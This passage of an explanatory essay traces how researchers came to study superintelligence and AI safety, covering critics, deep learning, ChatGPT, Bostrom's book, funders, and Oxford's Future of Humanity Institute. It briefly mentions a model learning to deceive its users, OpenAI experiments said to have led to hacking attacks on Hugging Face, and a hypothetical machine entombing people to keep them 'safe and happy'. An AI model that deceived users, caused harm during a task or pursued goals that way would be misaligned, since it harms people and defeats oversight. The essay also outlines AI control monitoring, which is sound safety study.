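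That demand is fair, since "it will improve itself" is a weak answer without evidence that it can. But some of Newport's evidence soon went out of date. In the earlier essay, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce more than basic demonstrations. By the spring of 2026, Claude was writing much of the code at Anthropic. Two months after he called self-improvement a trope, METR published measurements of AI speeding up AI research, which are relevant however old Good's idea is.

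Current results don't refute Newport's central claim. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is superhuman mathematics, but superintelligence has to be broad, and he may be right that it needs ideas nobody has had yet. Other observers have moved the opposite way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

An AI safety researcher gave the best reply to Newport's Tyrannosaurus analogy in the comments under his essay. The researcher agreed with Newport that language models wouldn't lead to superintelligence, but argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and some of the field's founders thought it might cause human extinction, people should certainly give talks about fences. He thought new approaches to AI could easily appear within 20 years, and people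 routinely plan that far ahead for retirement.

This reply is much stronger for 2026 than for 1990, when few people were trying to build a general machine and nobody was spending billions on it. Newport's comparison is therefore a better defence of the earlier generation than of the present one.

### Present harms

Another argument is that work on superintelligence takes time away from more urgent problems. Thorstad opens his article by suggesting that attention might go instead to bias, transparency and the labour market, where the evidence is better. Oren Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

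Russell replies to Etzioni that people won't enjoy a technology's benefits if they neglect its risks. After accidents such as Chernobyl, several countries gave up nuclear power or planned to. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast as it had just before Chernobyl.

There is little sign that research on superintelligence has taken much effort away from work on present harms. Only about one paper in 230 at the leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 was on the subjects closest to superintelligence, so those papers can't have displaced much work on bias. Much of the wider growth in AI safety has been in work on present harms, such as the misuse of existing models. Funding doesn't always go where critics fear, either. For example, Elon Musk's donation paid for Conitzer's work on how machines should make ethical decisions.

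The better evidence of a diversion comes from charity. Thorstad says the idea of an intelligence explosion helped shift donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its giving, away from causes such as global health and towards preventing existential catastrophes. The shift left people who would have received the money worse off, but it did not take money from computer science departments.

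Newport instead complains that chasing superintelligence directly causes harm. In the summer of 2026, experiments by OpenAI led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blames the attacks on OpenAI's eagerness to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. If he is right, that is a reason to restrain the companies trying to build superintelligence, but hardly a reason for universities to avoid studying it, since independent researchers might have noticed the danger.

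A focus on AI's present harms cannot explain or excuse much of the neglect before about 2010. Researchers who ignored superintelligence in the 1980s were mostly building expert systems and planning software, and few were studying bias.

### What people could have known in 1990 and 2010

Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't settle whether researchers were reasonable to neglect superhuman intelligence, and neither would a sudden halt in 2027. Similarly, a homeowner who cancels her fire insurance may have made a bad decision even if the house never burns down.

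In 1990 the case for working on other things was strong. Forecasts of human-level AI had mostly been too early, so experience gave researchers reason to discount them. AI's commercial boom had just ended, and no existing program could usefully improve itself. The timing was also hard to predict. Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress even over the 18 months to October 2026, when they had far better data.

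Those reasons justify most individual choices, but they don't fully justify neglect by the whole field. A few of the discipline's thousands of members could have worked on something unlikely, and little would have been lost if they had found nothing. They would also have had a starting point, since Wiener had stated the problem of control 30 years earlier and the mathematics of untrusted provers was developing fast.

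By 2010 it was much harder to say that there was nothing to work on, because Hutter's AIXI, Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Legg's thesis had all appeared. Many researchers still had good reason to think that no existing method would lead to human-level AI. Yet when Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most cited AI authors two or three years later, the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. A researcher who shared that view and expected preparation to take 40 years should have wanted someone to start immediately.

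## Why attention grew after 2012

More researchers began to take superintelligence seriously over the next few years. Selman, one of the chairs of AAAI's sceptical panel, reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers in his slides for the Future of Life Institute, about five years after the panel met. He attributed the change to progress that seemed to be accelerating dramatically. Other people credit or blame Bostrom's book, Elon Musk's money or the companies that build the most capable models. Most of these came too late to have started the change, though several of them clearly added to it.

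### Machines that could see

Selman thought the most important development was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that another system would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but for decades no system could. He said that even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, drove "blind". Once a program could recognise a cup or a spoken word, engineers could connect it to the planning methods they already had. Selman expected such combinations to be a "game changer".

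Progress in machine perception affects when Good's argument for an intelligence explosion might start to matter, though not whether it is valid, since the argument doesn't mention perception. If one missing ability has been holding back a dozen others, progress can speed up suddenly once that ability arrives. A researcher who had expected human-level AI in a hundred years then has reason to reconsider that estimate.

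Deep learning supplied the missing ability. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. Its top five guesses left out the right label for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Selman pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. AI researchers had not predicted the advance, and many had moved away from neural networks, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment of what was far off. Deep Blue's equally famous victory had not led to a comparable change, probably because its methods didn't carry over to other problems.

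Selman is a good witness because he had co-written the 2009 report that advised reassuring the public. But he didn't count how many researchers had changed their minds, and his hosts, who were promoting the subject, would have welcomed hearing that many had. He also found no consensus on what to do. Nobody could contain face recognition, which already existed, the way the biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments. He thought it more promising to build in safeguards, such as a separate AI module that would "watch" over a running system. The nonprofit Redwood Research later helped turn this kind of idea into a research programme called AI control.

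### ChatGPT gave researchers something to study

Published research changed much later than sentiment. In 2022, ten years after Hinton's network won the ImageNet contest, only 1% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences were on AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by 2026 the share had passed 8%.

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that ChatGPT increased attention to AI safety more by giving researchers something to experiment on than by convincing them that the subject mattered. The share of researchers who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority had already reached 69% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it hardly changed the next year. Most supporters of this research apparently supported it before many of them had done any.

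ChatGPT probably made researchers feel more urgency, since the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But most of the new papers examine, attack or protect existing models, which researchers could not have done before capable models existed. This gives some support to the researchers who had said there was nothing to study, many of whom studied these models once they were available.

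By 2026 AI was producing research-level results of its own, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and interest had spread far beyond computer science. On November 19, the day before Alpöge released that proof, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), in the military news site *Defense One*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Its summary mentions a "runaway loop" in which AI speeds up research.

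### Who read Bostrom's book

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, two years after the breakthrough in deep learning, and the book was partly a result of the same progress. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, and that its staff spent more time on AI as machine learning advanced in the early 2010s. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and its chapter on AI grew until AI became the subject of the whole book.

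The best-known arguments in the book were not new, but Bostrom put them in order. He described the growth of a machine's intelligence with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Suppose a machine's developers contribute 10 units of effort a year, and the machine contributes units equal to its ability, which starts at 1. At first people do 10/11 of the work. When the machine's ability reaches 10, it does half. Bostrom calls this the "crossover point". If recalcitrance stays the same, the machine does most of the work from then on, and its ability grows almost exponentially.

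The policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called Bostrom's book a "persuasive demolition" of what Bostrom had labelled the null hypothesis, the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. Brundage thought many critics had missed the point by listing the weaknesses of current AI. Bostrom accepted that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but argued that making them safe was hard enough to justify starting now. As an example of the difficulty, his colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

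Brundage didn't think the book settled whether there would be an intelligence explosion, and he reported objections from other researchers. Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, which is a problem for any theory that makes progress proportional to effort. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought AI might hit a wall of complexity that also limits human brains, which he suggested might also explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent.

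Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is "no one place to improve it", and one project could not race far ahead of the rest of the world. He has been right so far. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. But his objection applies to one company or country taking over, not to machines in general surpassing people. The evidence also does not yet cover what would happen after Bostrom's crossover point.

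Brundage worked at a centre for science policy, and his review appeared in *Futures*, so his verdict isn't evidence that computer scientists agreed. Their cool reception of Bostrom at AAAI's 2016 conference suggests that many did not. Selman listed perception, deep learning, large collections of human data, engineering teams and commercial interest among the reasons for the change in sentiment, but no book or argument.

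The book had more effect on people with money. Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In 2015 he and Musk helped found OpenAI. Ough raises the possibility that people like Altman would have been less alert to the power of general AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, the book helped to start the race that Bostrom was worried about.

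### Grants and new centres

Researchers' opinions had begun to change before much funding was available. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did DeepMind's founders. Elon Musk then gave $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his explanation, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Most of the money was for technical AI research, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge existential-risk research centre that Musk advised.

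Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first grants, and 37 teams won a total of about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 each for up to three years. Researchers are good at describing what they already do in the terms of a new grant programme, so the number of applications doesn't necessarily show that academics had long wanted to do this kind of research. Of the projects Kumar lists, only one, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly concerned superintelligent systems. Others were about explaining a robot's decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons.

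Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, won a grant to study how a learning system can recognise a situation its designers never anticipated. Seven months later, at AAAI's conference, he told Bostrom that he doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. The funders had not asked him to believe in one, and he could do useful work on safety without that belief.

Open Philanthropy, which added $1.186 million to the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, considered them the first explicitly intended to bring mainstream academics into the subject. It also reported that the organisers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out, possibly for that reason. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, was under-represented among the winners. The first round still supported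 more than 40 papers, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) narrowed its second round to the safety of artificial general intelligence and related strategy.

Funding had its clearest effect at Berkeley. In 2016 Stuart Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed or soon to be, and he did not plan to announce a new centre without substantially more. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5.56 million over five years, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened that year with Selman among its collaborators. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a further grant of about $12 million. Russell had been raising the question of success since 1995, and the grants paid for students and colleagues to work on it too.

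The sums are now much larger. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The head of the programme attributes the urgency mainly to progress in AI's abilities, the rise of programs that write software on their own, and AI companies' revenue. The recent money is therefore more an effect of progress than an independent cause of attention.

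Much of the funding also goes to organisations outside universities. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on AI debate. That is about nine times the two Berkeley grants combined. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, lists plans for 2026 that add up to about $1.8 billion, though many of its figures are guesses and some money appears twice. Schmidt Sciences, the only funder the digest describes as focused on academic research, accounts for about $20 million of this. The total for universities must be higher, since other funders support academics too.

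### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford had its institute ten years before this wave of funding. In 2005, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million. A small part of his gift paid for a few people to work for three years at Bostrom's new institute, inside the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford closed the institute on April 16, 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute lasted 19 years and had considerable influence on computer science. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of all the major language models now use this method. Grace and others also started their surveys of AI researchers at the institute.

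In 2020 the university froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Oxford's only public explanation was that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In January 2023 Bostrom published, and apologised for, a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, then concluded that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze began two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it.

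Both the university and the institute seem to have been at fault. After a funder and the university had approved one small grant, the institute's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. Jan Kulveit, who forecast the spread of COVID-19 there, was offered money to extend his forecasts to the whole world, but the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Another colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned in 2021 and criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

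The evidence that Oxford rejected the subject is weak. The same faculty kept the Global Priorities Institute, which Ough describes as less zany and easier for academics to make sense of. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory for big-picture thinking about AI, also in the philosophy faculty.

The conflict was more about how universities work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A department that expects to hire one specialist in ancient philosophy every 40 years is also poorly suited to a fast-growing group of mostly non-philosophers on temporary grants. Russell's centre was safer because he was a senior professor working in his own subject with colleagues from his own department.

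Many of the Oxford researchers continued their work elsewhere. Some joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no connection to the university, and dozens of former staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The closure therefore did little to reduce work on superintelligence, but it moved more of that work out of universities.

### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

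In May 2023 Hinton left Google over his fears about the future of AI. He was then the most cited researcher in computer science, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, cited warnings from AI developers when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI.

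Bengio signed too, despite his earlier published doubts. In 2015 he thought that AI might never get far beyond human intelligence. ChatGPT did not refute that idea, since it was well below human level at many tasks. But a person can hold that view and still worry about extinction, because millions of copies of a machine about as intelligent as a leading researcher could be dangerous enough.

Hinton and Bengio can't have started the growth of attention, because they came to it late and were responding to progress. They may have made it safer for others to follow. In 2015 Scott Alexander had to compile a list to show that any respected AI researchers took the risk seriously, and by 2023 nobody needed one. If researchers had been holding back to protect their reputations, the number of papers should have risen after the statement. It did, but ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier, so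 we can't tell how much each contributed.

Fisher and Severini think such endorsements deserve less weight than they get. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology changes history, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of that. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he was "mildly depressed". Temperament may explain why he is more worried than a colleague who has seen the same evidence, but unless his mood also changed in 2023, it doesn't explain well why he became more worried that year.

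### The shift to companies

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treat talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists and engineers at the leading companies pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". DeepMind had this goal from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, and former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic. Researchers who wanted to build such machines, or make them safe, could now get well-paid jobs doing so.

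They could also get far more computing power. According to Epoch AI, private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI reported that in about 2024, academics with access to AI chips typically had between one and eight, while the AI company xAI was training a model on 100,000. A job that takes xAI's cluster one day would take eight of the same chips about 34 years.

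Government money has not closed the computing gap between universities and companies. The largest academic computing commitment in American history is $457 million over ten years, for a centre at the University of Texas at Austin. The consultancy BCG compares this with what one large cloud company spends in a few weeks. Universities are short of money more than chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the leading AI developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so universities could rent more if they could afford it.

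The shift of new AI PhDs from universities to companies has partly reversed. In 2011 they were equally likely to go to either, and by 2020 nearly 70% went to companies. But Stanford HAI found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the additional graduates took academic jobs. Universities still have plenty of people who could study superintelligence.

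These researchers mostly have to study models that others built. In 2025, companies produced 93 of the 102 most notable new models, universities produced two, and companies and universities produced five more together. Developers released 81 of the 102 without their training code. The most common form of access, used for 47 of the models, was to let outsiders send questions over the internet without being able to look inside the model.

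These limits affect some kinds of research more than others. A university group can examine the inner workings of a model that anyone can download, and many developers still allow this. But it can't repeat the training of the largest models to find out when one first learned to deceive its users, and it can't study a model that a company keeps for internal use.

### Does talk of superintelligence serve the industry?

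Some critics think these companies are also the main reason people talk about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that the loudest warnings come from the people building the machines, and that this is no accident. In his account, an executive who warns of a dangerous machine and promises to build it responsibly becomes humanity's "reluctant guardian". He says investors then overlook the lack of profits, and politicians worry about imaginary machines instead of warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already controls. He adds that donors sympathetic to effective altruism spread the idea through universities and governments, and that young researchers go where the funding is.

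He grants that the early theorists clarified questions of control and long-term risk, and that Bostrom organised many incoherent fears into a rigorous framework. He mainly objects to what happened when companies took up their ideas.

The companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and O'Sullivan is right that people should listen to them with that in mind. But commercial interest can't explain where the concern came from, since Turing, Wiener and Good had nothing to sell. It also poorly explains the change Selman described, which came before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. It fits the years after 2022 much better, when the companies had famous products and needed enormous investments.

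O'Sullivan's account of regulation is harder to accept. He says the role of guardian requires "minimal regulation", yet most of his examples are of governments putting extra obligations on the companies that build the largest models, such as the American order that made them share safety information. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, makes the opposite accusation, that chief executives who warn about AI want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. Either motive is possible, but if warnings count as self-interested whether they lead to more rules or fewer, the accusation is weak evidence about whether the warnings are true.

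Hinton also doesn't fit O'Sullivan's argument well, because he gave up a position at Google before issuing his warning. Toner's testimony suggests that many people still at the companies are sincere. Self-interest could still influence them, since people easily believe things that make their work important.

Two of O'Sullivan's factual claims don't fit the record. He says that predictions of human-level AI always put it a conveniently short five to 20 years away, but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, 45 years later. He also says that young researchers are flocking to superintelligence for the money, but only about one in 230 papers at the main conferences is on the subjects closest to it.

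His question about who decides what kinds of AI to build is still a good one, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Chips, models and training code are concentrated in a few companies, which gives those companies most of the power to decide, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

### How much of the growth is academic?

Progress in AI is the cause that best fits the dates. It came before the change in sentiment that Selman reported, and before the much larger rise in papers after 2022. It is also the reason most participants give, though they would rather credit evidence than funding. The arguments about losing control of machines had been available for decades without attracting many researchers, so they can't explain the timing by themselves. But without them, better image recognition would have given researchers no reason to worry about it. Money mattered most in paying for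 academic posts and students, as at Berkeley.

Whether this growth counts as academic engagement depends on the kind of work. The growth in AI safety papers extends well beyond organisations favoured by a few donors, since most of the 2026 papers had no verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. Some of their authors work for companies, but many university researchers now work on AI safety.

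Research specifically on superhuman machines depends much more on companies and donors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff wrote the first papers on AI debate, and only companies can experiment on their own unreleased models. A professor who wants to run such experiments usually needs a company's permission or a donor's money, and often both.

Theory is the main exception, because a theorist can prove a result about an all-powerful machine without access to one. University researchers have added several theorems on debate, and donors have also taken an interest. In 2026, 12 days after first speaking with the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.
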